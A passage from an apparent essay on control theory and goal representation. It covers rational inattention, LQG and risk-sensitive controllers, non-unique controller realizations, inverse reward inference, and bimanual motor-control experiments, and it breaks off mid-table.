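With equal weights, each variable gets half a bit and keeps an error of 0.5. With weights of 2 and 1, the errors are 0.35 and 0.71. With weights of 4 and 1, the first variable's weight times its error starts at 4 and falls to 1 only when the agent has used the entire bit on that variable. The second variable then gets no information, and the same is true for any more extreme ratio.

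Sims set a hard limit on information, but Maćkowiak and colleagues note that most recent work penalizes each bit instead. The table compares the two approaches, with a penalty of 0.69 per bit in the last two columns.

| Weights | Errors with one bit to spend | Errors when each bit has a price | Bits bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.35 and 0.71 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 1.5 |
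| 4 and 1 | 0.25 and 1.00 | 0.13 and 0.50 | 2 |

If information has a fixed price, a higher weight on the first variable doesn't affect the second, because the agent buys more information. If capacity is fixed instead, more attention to one variable leaves less for the other. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a model of financial contagion that depends on this tradeoff. In it, investors with limited capacity move their attention from a healthy market to a distressed one, and this shift affects the healthy market too.

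The goal can also determine which combination of variables the agent learns about. *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems* (Fulton, 2017) treats the agent as choosing the whole covariance matrix of its remaining uncertainty. If the agent only needs the sum of the two variables, it should use its bit to learn about the sum, which reduces the sum's variance from 2 to 0.5. Using half a bit on each variable would only reduce it to 1. After learning about the sum, the agent's errors about the two variables have a correlation of −0.6, although the variables are independent. The correlation would be +0.6 if the agent needed the difference instead.

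In a yes-or-no decision, the best signal may even incorporate the goal. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer who will hire an applicant only if the applicant's quality is above some minimum. The employer should acquire a signal only of whether quality is above that minimum, because any further information would be wasted. If the minimum later rose, the employer could not tell from the old signals which accepted applicants still qualified.

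In all these examples, the agent updates its belief correctly on the signals it receives, but the goal affects which signals are chosen. Whether the goal is in the estimator therefore depends on whether the estimator includes that choice. It does if the estimator is defined as everything between the raw observations and the estimate.

### Testing the theory on perception

The theory makes a precise prediction about how payoffs should affect perception. Suppose a person looks at a display that is equally likely to be one of two kinds and earns a reward $r$ for naming the right one. If information has a price $\lambda$, in the same units as the reward, the formula that Maćkowiak and colleagues give for choice probabilities implies that the person is right with probability

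$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\lambda}}.$$

Someone who is right 75% of the time for a reward of $1 should be right 90% of the time for $2 and 96% for $3. If the person instead had a fixed capacity and used all of it on the display, the size of the reward would not change their accuracy.

Early perceptual experiments suggest that it is too simple to assume every bit of information is equally hard to acquire. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe studies by Caplin and Dean and by Dean and Neligh in which people had to assess a number of balls. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but the formula implies that the two tasks are equally hard, because both require answering one equally uncertain yes-or-no question. In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual location. The standard measure of information predicts that errors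 won't depend on how likely a location is.

These two findings are about how similar the alternatives are and how often each location is used, not the effect of payoffs. They show that how hard it is to get information depends on the senses as well as on the number of bits. The qualitative prediction that people learn more about what matters more doesn't require the standard measure, and Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to hold under most other reasonable measures.

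A task with only one variable can also hide the effect of a goal on attention. *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention* (Luo and Young, 2014) compares an agent that chooses its information within a fixed capacity with one that receives a signal with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. The two agents follow the same policy when there is one variable but not when there are several. An experiment to test whether a goal shapes perception therefore needs at least two variables between which the agent must divide its attention.

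### Choosing what a controller senses

*LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter, 2015) applies the same idea to control theory. The controller observes the full state of a linear system, but it should use as little of that information as possible while keeping the quadratic cost below a limit $D$. The paper measures this use by *directed information*, which counts only the information flowing from states to actions and excludes the effect of actions on later states.

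The best policy provably has three stages. A *virtual sensor* measures certain combinations of the state variables and adds Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter turns the results into an estimate, and the usual LQG control law acts on the estimate. The virtual sensor can be a calculation that discards information the controller doesn't need, so it doesn't require a physical device.

The filter and the control law still separate, but the engineer has to design the control law first. Its gain determines the matrix $K^\top SK$, which penalizes estimation errors in the LQG proof. The sensor is no longer fixed, so the engineer can use this matrix to decide which errors are worth reducing and design the virtual sensor to reduce them. The filter comes last because it depends on the sensor.

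Suppose that in the one-variable system from the LQG section, imperfect information may add at most 0.618 per step to the cost. If the state weight $Q$ is 1, the error variance can be as high as 0.618, which requires 0.69 bits per step and a sensor with a noise variance of 1. If $Q$ is 4, each error adds four times as much to the cost, so the error variance has to fall to 0.155. That requires 1.45 bits per step and a sensor with a noise variance of 0.18, and the filter gain rises from 0.618 to 0.866. When the sensor was fixed, the same change in $Q$ left the filter gain at 0.618.

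Tanaka and colleagues ran their method on a randomly generated system with four state variables and varied the limit on the cost.

| Limit on average cost | Information needed per step | Combinations of variables sensed |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.13 bits | 3 |
| 40 | 3.27 bits | 2 |
| 80 | 1.60 bits | 1 |

As the limit rises, the sensor drops whole combinations of variables and measures the remaining ones less precisely. The controller needs at least 1.17 bits per step to keep the system stable, no matter how high the limit is. This minimum depends only on how fast the system's unstable parts grow, so it is the same for every goal that requires stability.

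Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, found a similar structure when a sensor sends its readings to the controller over a limited channel. The best encoder minimises a weighted sum of squared estimation errors, with weights that come from the control cost, and the controller then treats the estimate as the true state. This structure holds even though the controller's actions can affect future estimation errors. It can fail if the designer restricts the encoder or the controller, for example by limiting where the encoder can set its thresholds or by allowing the controller only the actions −1, 0 and 1.

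### Fewer internal variables than the system has

A controller may also have too little memory to track the full state of the system. A large flexible spacecraft can bend in infinitely many ways, so a Kalman filter that tracked all of them would need infinitely many variables, but the spacecraft's computer can store only a few.

A simple case shows why the goal then matters. Suppose an agent sees two independent variables exactly, but can store only one weighted sum of them before it has to estimate both. It should store only the variable with the larger product of variance and the weight the goal gives to errors in it. If the variances are equal and the error weights are 2 and 1, the agent should store the first variable perfectly and forget the second. If the second error weight rises above 2, it should store the second variable instead. With error weights of 2 and 1, an agent limited to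 one bit of information rather than one weighted sum would keep some information about each variable.

Hyland and Bernstein solved the general problem for linear systems in 1984. They fixed the number of internal variables in the controller and looked for the controller of that size with the lowest average quadratic cost. Bernstein and Hyland (1986), in *The Optimal Projection Equations for Finite-Dimensional Fixed-Order Dynamic Compensation of Infinite-Dimensional Systems*, extended the result to systems like the spacecraft.

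In a controller with fewer variables than the system, the two independent Riccati equations for the filter and the control law each gain an extra term. In continuous time and with the symbols used earlier for the LQG problem, they become

$$0 = A\Sigma + \Sigma A^\top + W - F + \tau_\perp F\tau_\perp^\top, \qquad F = \Sigma C^\top V^{-1}C\Sigma,$$
$$0 = A^\top P + PA + Q - G + \tau_\perp^\top G\tau_\perp, \qquad G = PBR^{-1}B^\top P.$$

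The matrix $\tau$ is a *projection* that keeps as many combinations of state variables as the controller can store and removes the rest. The matrix $\tau_\perp = I - \tau$ extracts the part that $\tau$ removes. In a full-sized controller, $\tau_\perp$ is zero, so the extra terms disappear.

Finding $\tau$ takes two more equations. One gives a matrix that measures how strongly the sensor readings move each combination of variables in the controller's estimate, and the other gives a matrix that measures how much each combination matters for the cost of control. The projection comes from the product of these two matrices, much as the agent with one stored number compared products of variance and weight. The first equation contains $P$ and the second contains $\Sigma$, so all four have to be solved together. As a result, the cost weights can affect the filter, and the sensor noise can affect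 the control law.

Bernstein and Hyland say this coupling portrays the "demise of the classical separation principle". They also point out that designing the full LQG controller and then deleting variables doesn't generally produce the best small controller, so the reduction has to be part of the design from the start. Their equations are necessary conditions, so every optimal controller of the type they consider satisfies them, but a controller that satisfies them need not be optimal.

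A full-sized controller's internal variables are optimal estimates of the system's state variables, but those of a smaller controller "may bear no resemblance to the plant states" (Haddad and Bernstein, 1988, *Unified optimal projection equations for simultaneous reduced-order, robust modelling, estimation and control*). Haddad and Bernstein suggest adding a penalty for estimation errors to the objective, so that the smaller controller's variables also estimate selected state variables. The resulting controller is generally worse at control, because it uses some of its limited memory for information that the control task doesn't need.

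### When the owner dreads large losses

Limits on information and memory affect what an estimator can hold. An owner's attitude to risk can change the estimate even if the controller has plenty of both. The mathematician Peter Whittle studied a version of the LQG problem in which the owner minimises

$$\frac{2}{\theta}\log E\left[e^{\theta J/2}\right],$$

where $J$ now stands for the total cost that actually occurs, before averaging. When $\theta$ is small, this is roughly the average cost plus $\theta/4$ times its variance. A positive $\theta$ therefore describes an owner who would accept a somewhat higher average cost to avoid rare disasters.

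Suppose a room is $x$ degrees too warm, and a controller's belief about $x$ is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.5. The controller can cool the room once, by choosing a negative $u$, and the loss is $(x+u)^2 + Ru^2$, where $R$ is the price of electricity. The table gives the best action for an owner who minimizes the average loss and for one with $\theta = 1$.

| Price of electricity $R$ | Action for the average cost | Action with $\theta = 1$ | Estimate that would explain the second action |
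|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.33 | 2.67 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.67 | 3.33 |

In every row, the risk-averse controller acts as if it used the ordinary control law with the estimate in the last column. That estimate is

$$\check{x} = \frac{\hat{x}}{1-\theta\Sigma P},$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of the belief, and $Px^2$ is the lowest remaining cost if the state is visible. In this example, $P = R/(1+R)$. The adjusted estimate therefore depends on costs that haven't occurred yet.

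One way to understand the formula is to imagine an opponent who chooses the true temperature to make the cost high, but is penalized for choosing one that the evidence makes unlikely. The opponent chooses a warmer room when electricity is expensive, because extra heat is then costly to remove. If electricity is free, a warmer room gains the opponent nothing, because the controller would cancel the extra heat.

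With a single decision, risk aversion doesn't have to affect the estimator. The controller could keep its ordinary belief and build the risk aversion into the control law, since the best action can also be written as $-\hat{x}/(1 + R(1-\theta\Sigma))$. This no longer works over several steps, because the exponential multiplies the effects of past and future costs and so gives more weight to possible histories with high past costs. The controller doesn't know exactly what those costs were, because it never saw the true states. If the state was far from its target a step ago, it is often still far away now, and a belief about the current state alone doesn't include the extra weight that such histories should get.

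The risk-sensitive filter adds this weight at every step. After each reading, and before predicting the next state, it replaces the mean $\hat{x}_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ with

$$\hat{x}_t' = (I-\theta\Sigma_tQ)^{-1}\hat{x}_t, \qquad \Sigma_t' = (\Sigma_t^{-1}-\theta Q)^{-1}.$$

The rest of the filter is unchanged, except that the prediction variance is now $A\Sigma_t'A^\top + W$. The state weight $Q$ in the cost now affects the filter, pushing the estimate away from the target and increasing its variance. In the one-variable system with $\theta = 0.1$, the long-run filter gain is 0.625 if $Q$ is 1 and 0.653 if $Q$ is 4. Without the cost's effect, it would be 0.618 in both cases.

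*H-infinity control* leads to the same equations without assuming anything about the probabilities of disturbances. It aims to guarantee that the total cost never exceeds $\gamma^2$ times the total size of the disturbances and measurement errors. The engineer sets $\theta = 1/\gamma^2$, and $W$ and $V$ specify how to measure the size of disturbances instead of how often they occur. A stricter guarantee has the same effect as a greater aversion to risk, and if the guarantee is too strict, no controller can provide it. In *Robustness and Information Processing*, Kasa describes such methods as games against an opponent who chooses the worst disturbances, and tries to relate them to the limits on information that Sims studied.

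A risk-averse controller's estimate of the state can be biased by design. A researcher who compared the estimate with the true state would find that the bias changed with the controller's goal, even if the controller had a perfect model of the system and unlimited memory.

### Large networks and small tasks

Most trained networks have no explicit limit on information, and a network for a simple control task often has far more units than the task has variables. In the two-variable example, the second variable drops out if the ratio of the weights is at least $4^b$, where $b$ is the number of bits available. That threshold is 4 with one bit and about a million with ten. A network with ample capacity therefore gains little by dropping a variable just because it matters less than another.

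If acquiring information is penalized even slightly, an optimal agent learns nothing about variables that are irrelevant to its goal. Without a penalty, the theory doesn't predict whether the agent keeps them, because keeping them does no harm. Training doesn't directly reward a network for keeping such variables, but it may not penalize keeping them either, so only experiments can show whether networks discard them.

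What a limited agent should store also depends on when it learns its goal. Suppose the weights in the one-bit example are equally likely to be 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. An agent that knows the weights before it gathers information can ignore the less important variable, and its average weighted error is 2. An agent that learns them only afterwards should give each variable half a bit, which raises the average to 2.5. Its estimator is the same for both goals because it gathers information before it knows which goal it has. A network that receives its goal as a late input is in a similar position, while one trained for a single goal can allocate its capacity to suit that goal from the start.

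Hyland and Bernstein's result depends on the size of the network relative to its environment. A recurrent network (one that carries internal activity from one step to the next) with 100 units can easily store the state of a two-variable system. The same network in a car can't store everything about a city street, and even a very large model can't represent every detail of the world its text describes. Finding that a large network keeps a complete, goal-independent estimate in a small laboratory task is therefore weak evidence that it would do so in a much richer environment.

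The theorem also doesn't apply exactly to such networks, because it assumes a linear controller. A nonlinear network can sometimes represent several variables with fewer units, at least if its units are precise enough. Even a network with units to spare may not learn a full estimate, because training can still produce a compact solution, like the chip that heated a room with two stored constants.

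Adding units to a network doesn't remove the effect of risk, which depends on the training objective. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average total reward, and an optimal policy for that objective doesn't need a biased estimate. A network trained to perform well in the worst case, or to avoid large losses, might learn a biased estimate.

The way a designer adds up the reward can also change what an agent has to keep track of. Suppose a delivery robot has a battery that never runs out, and its reward falls by a fixed amount for each unit of energy it uses. The robot can forget how much energy it has already used, because that doesn't affect the best next move. If it instead gets a reward only when the whole trip stays below an energy limit, it has to keep a running total. The second goal adds this total to the state, even though the physical environment is the same.

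## Does a two-part solution imply a two-part mechanism?

The separation principle doesn't imply that a trained network that always chooses the optimal action in an LQG problem must contain a Kalman filter and a control law. The principle concerns only the cost of a policy, which is the same for any two devices that follow that policy, even if they work differently inside.

A *realization* is one of the many internal mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. The chip that used two stored constants to control a room's heater was a realization of the heater's policy, although it contained no estimate. Other realizations contain an estimate, but in a form that is hard to recognise or to tell apart from the goal.

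### Mixing the internal variables

A linear controller with memory updates a list of internal variables $\xi_t$ from its observations and computes its actions from them:

$$\xi_{t+1} = F\xi_t + Gy_t, \qquad u_t = H\xi_t.$$

For any invertible matrix $T$, a second controller can store $T\xi_t$ instead, replacing $F$ with $TFT^{-1}$, $G$ with $TG$ and $H$ with $HT^{-1}$. If both controllers start from matching values, they respond identically to every sequence of observations.

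A change of coordinates can mix a goal with an estimate. Suppose one heater stores its temperature estimate, 20.5, and its setpoint, 20, while another stores their sum, 40.5, and their difference, 0.5. If the owner turns the dial down to 17, the sum becomes 37.5 and the difference 3.5. Someone searching the second heater for a component that holds the setpoint would not find one, because both stored numbers also change with the estimate. The setpoint is still there as a combination of the two numbers, (37.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 17.

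*Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) examines how this freedom affects a learning algorithm that adjusts $F$, $G$ and $H$ directly to lower the LQG cost. The cost is the same for every choice of $T$. If a controller has $n$ internal variables and none is redundant, its equivalent versions form an $n^2$-dimensional set, so a controller with ten variables can change in 100 independent directions without affecting its behaviour.

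They also prove that a controller is optimal if learning stops there with zero slope in the cost and the controller has as many internal variables as the system has state variables, with none redundant. All such optimal controllers are the same one in different coordinates. Learning can also stall at a worse controller, but only at one with redundant variables. In their simplest example, the state obeys $\dot{x} = x + u$ plus noise, and all weights and noise intensities are 1. The optimal controller can multiply its sensor input by $2.41/T$ when updating its internal variable, then multiply that variable by $-2.41\,T$ to get the action, for any nonzero number $T$. The internal variable is the Kalman estimate when $T = 1$ and minus half the estimate when $T = -2$, and the cost is the same in both cases.

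This ambiguity is fairly mild, because a researcher who knows the true states can recover the estimate by fitting a linear function that undoes the mixing. The next kind remains even in a controller with only one internal variable.

### Two controllers that act identically

Take again the one-variable LQG system in which $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 1, with a controller that uses the long-run gains $K$ and $L$. Its estimate follows

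$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = (1-L)(\hat{x}_k + u_k) + Ly_{k+1}.$$

Because $u_k = -K\hat{x}_k$, the estimate can be eliminated, which leaves a rule that mentions only actions and readings:

$$u_{k+1} = (1-K)(1-L)\,u_k - KL\,y_{k+1}.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben each own such a controller. Ann dislikes effort and has an accurate sensor, so her effort weight $R$ is 4 and her noise variance $V$ is 1. Ben minds effort less and has a noisy sensor, so his $R$ is 1 and his $V$ is 4. The state weight and the process noise are 1 for both. Each controller starts with an estimate of zero and then receives readings of 10 and 5.

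| | Ann's controller | Ben's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control gain $K$ | 0.390 | 0.618 |
| Filter gain $L$ | 0.618 | 0.390 |
| Estimate after the reading of 10 | 6.18 | 3.90 |
| Action | −2.41 | −2.41 |
| Estimate after the reading of 5 | 4.53 | 2.86 |
| Action | −1.77 | −1.77 |

The two controllers disagree about the state at every step and still choose the same actions. They always will, because both follow the rule

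$$u_{k+1} = 0.233\,u_k - 0.241\,y_{k+1}.$$

Swapping $K$ and $L$ changes neither coefficient. The gains can be swapped because the Riccati equations for estimation and control are mirror images, a relationship that *Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) traces to Kalman and Bucy. From enough actions and readings, a researcher could work out that the gains are 0.390 and 0.618, but not which is $K$ and which is $L$.

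Each controller is optimal for its owner and its sensor. If both were connected to the same sensor, at most one would be using the right noise variance. A researcher who knew that the sensor's variance was 1, and assumed that the controller's designer knew it too, could conclude that the effort weight was 4. Without that assumption, the researcher couldn't distinguish a goal that penalizes effort heavily from a belief that the sensor is noisy.

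If the researcher also doesn't know how strong the designer assumed the actuator was, the number of candidates grows from two to infinitely many. A controller with $R = 2$ and $V = 2$ follows the same rule if its model overstates the actuator's strength by 11%. Any effort weight below about 10 will fit, as long as $V = 4/R$ and the model misstates the actuator's strength by the matching amount.

A third device could follow the rule directly, storing only its last action and the two coefficients, 0.233 and 0.241. Multiplying the stored action by −2.56 gives Ann's estimate, and multiplying it by −1.62 gives Ben's. A researcher who found that the device's memory predicted the state could not tell from this whether the device contained Ann's filter, Ben's filter or neither.

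The difference matters when somebody changes the goal. Suppose the penalty on effort falls to a quarter of its value. In Ann's controller, $K$ rises from 0.390 to 0.618, and a device that follows the direct rule needs new coefficients of 0.146 and 0.382. In Ben's, $K$ rises from 0.618 to 0.828, and the new coefficients are 0.105 and 0.323. The same device therefore needs a different edit depending on whose goal it was built to serve.

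### Which part is the estimator?

Ann and Ben's case is an instance of a general fact about linear controllers. *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers* (Antsaklis, 1987) notes that any controller that stabilizes a linear system can be implemented with an *observer*, an estimator that runs a model of the system and corrects it with the readings. *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators* (Alazard and Apkarian, 1999) gives ways to compute such forms for controllers with any number of internal variables.

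Alazard (2012) explains the procedure in *Control design and gain-scheduling using observer-based structures*. A controller and the system it controls form a loop, and the loop has *modes*, patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink at their own rate. If the system and the controller each have $n$ variables, the loop has $2n$ modes. The engineer picks $n$ modes to count as control, and the other $n$ then describe how the estimation error dies away. Each workable choice gives different gains for the same controller.

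In the one-variable system, one mode shrinks to 0.61 of its size at each step and the other to 0.38. Assigning the slower mode to control gives Ann's controller, and assigning it to estimation gives Ben's. With ten variables on each side, there are up to 184,756 ways to divide the modes between control and estimation, although many may not give real-valued gains.

Alazard's example is a simplified missile with two state variables, the angle of attack and its rate of change. The controller he starts from has two internal variables, and the loop has four modes with decay rates of 1, 2, 2 and 2. He counts the modes with rates 1 and 2 as control. This gives control gains of 3 and 3 and estimator gains of 4 and 5, plus a term that responds directly to the latest prediction error. The other choice is to count two modes with rate 2 as control, which works out to control gains of 5 and 4 and estimator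 gains of 3 and 3, with the same extra term. In both versions, the internal variables settle on the missile's true angle and rate, and the missile follows the same path.

The division can also fail because it would require complex gains, even though the controller itself works with real numbers. Suppose a tank's level accumulates whatever a pump adds, and the controller responds to a smoothed version of the reading. For one such controller, which Alazard writes as $2/(s+2)$, the only observer-based forms have gains of $1+i$ and $1-i$, where $i$ is the square root of −1.

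When the controller has more variables than the system, the observer-based form needs an additional component that processes prediction errors, so "estimator plus control law" no longer fully describes the controller. But nearly any linear controller that stabilizes its system and has at least as many variables can be written in observer-based form, with or without that component. Being able to write a network's policy this way is therefore very weak evidence that the network computes it this way.

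The choice of realization still matters in practice, because two realizations that behave identically can behave differently once they are edited. Alazard compares two realizations of each of two missile controllers: an observer-based one, whose internal variables estimate the angle and its rate, and one whose variables have no straightforward physical meaning. He then blends the first controller into the second over five seconds by gradually changing the numbers in their matrices. Blending the observer-based versions keeps the missile stable throughout. With the other versions, the controller that results after two seconds does not stabilize the missile, even though the starting and final controllers behave exactly as their observer-based counterparts do.

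### From behaviour back to a goal

The problem of recovering an objective from behaviour is older than machine learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started with an optimal policy and a system's constraints and looked for the criterion or criteria that would produce that policy. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. For a system with a visible state and one actuator, his answer was essentially that the law must stabilize the system and its feedback must not amplify disturbances of any frequency at the actuator.

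Some control laws therefore optimise no quadratic cost at all. Those that do optimise one usually optimise many. Suppose a controller pushes a block along a frictionless track, with $x$ its distance from the target and $v$ its velocity, and the owner minimises the total over time of

$$x^2 + 2v^2 + u^2.$$

The best control law is $u = -x - 2v$. A second owner adds a term $xv$ to the cost, which is positive while the block moves away from the target and negative while it returns. Over any run that ends at the target, this term adds up to minus half the square of the starting distance, regardless of the block's path. The same law is therefore best for both owners, and nobody can tell their costs apart by observing the block.

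An ambiguity like this is harmless if the researcher only wants to predict or copy the controller in the same system. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse one that arises when the agent may not be optimising its goal well. The paper models an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the environment and the complete policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

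Without further assumptions, we cannot separate an agent's reward function from its planner by observing its behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, such as one that outputs that policy whatever the reward. The heater's behaviour fits an agent that wants 20 °C and pursues it competently. It also fits an agent that hates 20 °C and always chooses the worst available action by its own standards, and one that wants nothing and has a fixed habit.

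One might hope to rule out the strange candidates because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward, and find that this doesn't help. Three degenerate explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent has a reward of zero everywhere, and its planner always outputs the observed policy.
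- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action it in fact takes, and its planner maximises immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever action it in fact takes, and its planner minimises immediate reward.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the policy. And if a sensible explanation exists, reversing the sign of its reward and making the planner undo the reversal gives another that is nearly as short but has the opposite goal.

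They argue that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must record exactly how strong each human bias is and settle many questions on which people disagree. This is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the result about the reversed goal doesn't depend on it. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

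Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the agent that don't come from its behaviour. In their setting, the observer knows the environment but not how rational the agent is. Ann and Ben's controllers are both perfectly rational, but the observer doesn't know which sensor each was designed for. Neither case rules out learning the goal by looking inside the agent.

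### Two-part machines for problems that don't separate

The opposite inference fails too, since a device may have two parts even when the best policy for its problem doesn't. The simplest case is a device that isn't optimal. The regulators that Åström saw working in paper mills re-estimated the process and then acted as if the estimates were exact, although an optimal controller would sometimes have probed the process to improve them.

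A controller's parts can also be physically separate even if they had to be designed together. The best small controller for a flexible spacecraft comes from equations in which the filter and the control law depend on each other. Once an engineer has solved them, the filter and the control law can go on separate circuit boards. A new goal would call for changes to both boards, but an engineer could replace just one and accept some loss of performance.

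Even an optimal policy that seems to need a biased estimator may not need one. Suppose Ann becomes slightly averse to large losses, with a risk parameter $\theta$ of 0.02. Eliminating the estimate from the risk-sensitive controller gives

$$u_{k+1} = 0.224\,u_k - 0.263\,y_{k+1}.$$

An ordinary Kalman filter with a gain of 0.603, followed by a control gain of 0.436, implements the same rule. It is the optimal controller for a risk-neutral owner with an effort weight of 2.96 and a sensor variance of 1.09. So a machine with an unbiased estimate of the state can carry out the risk-averse policy exactly. This doesn't always work. With $\theta = 0.1$, the same calculation gives complex gains, as in the tank with the smoothed reading.

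Alazard carried out a similar conversion for a launch vehicle, using H-infinity control to design controllers for various moments in the flight. The software returned controllers whose internal variables had no physical meaning, and he rewrote each one as an observer with a control law so that he could blend smoothly from one to the next. Unlike a researcher with a trained network, he knew which of the loop's modes to count as estimation, because half of them came from a Kalman filter and a frequency filter that he had specified himself.

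### Why training might still favour separate parts

So a two-part solution doesn't logically require a two-part mechanism. A trained network could still be likely to have one if training favours mechanisms that are small, or that work in situations that didn't come up in training.

Storage gives a reason to expect a two-part mechanism only when the goal varies. For a system with ten state variables, one sensor, one actuator and a single goal, a factored controller has to store 40 numbers in the most compact coordinates: 20 for the system's model, ten for the filter gain and ten for the control gain. A merged controller with the same behaviour needs only 20, because it doesn't store the model and the gains separately.

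Each extra goal then adds ten numbers to the factored controller, for a new control gain, and 20 to the merged controller, because a new goal can change every coefficient. With more than three goals, the factored controller is smaller. With 50 goals, it stores 530 numbers, compared with 1,000 for the merged controller.

Separate gains also have an advantage in generalisation. Suppose a controller has to cope with 100 effort weights and 100 levels of sensor noise, which makes 10,000 combinations. A device with separate gains could learn every control gain at one noise level and every filter gain at one effort weight, and after those 199 combinations it could handle all the rest. A device that learned merged coefficients separately for each combination would have covered about 2% of them. A real network might do better than that by interpolating between similar cases, so the advantage of separate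 parts may be smaller than in this example.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls the general question, which is still open, the *agent-like structure problem*. The conjecture is that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes, even when conditions change. The probability is supposed to approach 1 as the system becomes larger or more capable. The search process has to be a real subsystem that takes in a problem, returns a plan and exchanges almost nothing else with the rest of the system. Proving that the system behaves as if it had these parts isn't enough, which rules out results like the good regulator theorem.

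The conjecture is about large systems in rich environments, so the one-variable controllers are not counterexamples. A better challenge is a program that keeps only a plan. In each round, it fits a rough world model to some of its data, adjusts the plan slightly to work better in that model, and deletes the model. After enough rounds, the plan works well on average across the models that the data support, yet the program never stores an overall model of the world. But it does far more computation than a program that fits one good model and reuses it. If training or hardware limits computation, that limit may push a network towards separate parts.

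Even then, the parts might not divide where a researcher would like. A delivery robot with one permanent goal still has many temporary ones, such as reaching a lift, a charging point or a particular door. A reusable map would help with all of them, so the arguments from storage and generalisation apply to its temporary goals. Those arguments don't imply that the robot would store its permanent goal separately, because that goal never changes while the robot learns. The preference for delivering parcels could be spread through whatever process chooses the next temporary goal.

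## Do brains have separate circuits for estimation and control?

A person uses the same arm for many goals each day, so the arguments from storage and generalisation suggest that the brain, too, would benefit from keeping one reusable model of the arm and changing only the goal. Neuroscientists can look for this division by studying people in whom a stroke or a magnetic pulse has disturbed one part of the brain and left the rest working.

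Much of this research builds on *optimal feedback control*, a theory of movement that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002. It treats the brain as a controller much like the one in the LQG problem. Sensory signals are noisy and delayed, so an estimator combines them with a prediction of what the body is doing. A *forward model* makes this prediction from a copy of the motor command.

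Rapid eye movements typically last 50 to 80 milliseconds, too short for vision to guide them, yet the eye partly corrects its errors mid-movement. *A computational neuroanatomy for motor control* (Shadmehr and Krakauer, 2008) suggests that the brain makes these corrections using an internal estimate of the eye's state, which it predicts from a copy of the motor command.

In this theory, the control law corrects an error only if the error threatens the task, which researchers call the *minimal intervention principle*. The brain doesn't plan a path and then force the limb to follow it. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares this to steering a boat, where a gust of wind needs a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

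### One cursor or two

Suppose a person controls a cursor that sits halfway between their hands. If the left hand drifts 2 cm to the left and the right hand drifts 2 cm to the right, the cursor stays where it was and there is nothing to correct. If something pushes only the left hand 2 cm to the left, the cursor moves 1 cm to the left. To bring it back, the left hand could move 2 cm to the right, or both hands could move 1 cm to the right. If effort grows with the square of the correction, sharing it takes half the effort (1 + 1 instead of 4).

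Diedrichsen (2007) tested this prediction in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*. Ten people reached 10 cm with both hands at once, each hand holding a robotic handle. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, the two hands moved a single cursor, shown at their average position. On half the trials, a robot pushed one hand sideways.

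When one hand was pushed, only that hand corrected if there were two cursors, but with one cursor the other hand began to help 190 milliseconds after the start of the movement. Even when neither hand was pushed, the final positions of the two hands had a correlation of −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two, so people left errors uncorrected if they cancelled out.

On some trials Diedrichsen hid the cursors during the movement, so the arms and the available sensory feedback were the same in both conditions, and only what people thought they were controlling differed. The other hand still helped in the one-cursor condition, so the change in the goal must have changed the corrections.

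A controller with a reusable estimate and an adjustable control law would behave this way, but so would one with a separate set of merged coefficients for each task. The experiment also found that the goal affected what people learned from the same push. After a push to one hand, they adjusted the starting direction of their next movement, and with one cursor they adjusted both hands.

Researchers disagree about how close the corrections were to optimal. Diedrichsen reports that they quantitatively matched the theory's predictions, which came from a model of the arm with its stiffness fitted to the pushed hand. Shadmehr and Krakauer think the free hand should have made far more of the correction, since no force was resisting it. They can't tell whether the error is in the assumed cost function, the model of the arm or the account of estimation.

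### Noise that grows with the command

In the LQG problem, the estimation error doesn't depend on the action, because the action is known exactly. In muscles, however, the standard deviation of the force grows roughly in proportion to the force, so a large command adds more uncertainty than a small one. The action then has a dual effect, and the filter and the control law are no longer independent.

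Suppose, for example, that the actuator in the one-variable LQG system adds noise with a standard deviation equal to half the size of the action. The table compares the best constant gains with and without this extra noise.

| Change | $K$, ordinary noise | $L$, ordinary noise | $K$, noisy actuator | $L$, noisy actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.635 |
| Effort weight $R = 4$ | 0.390 | 0.618 | 0.366 | 0.628 |
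| Measurement noise $V = 4$ | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.537 | 0.405 |

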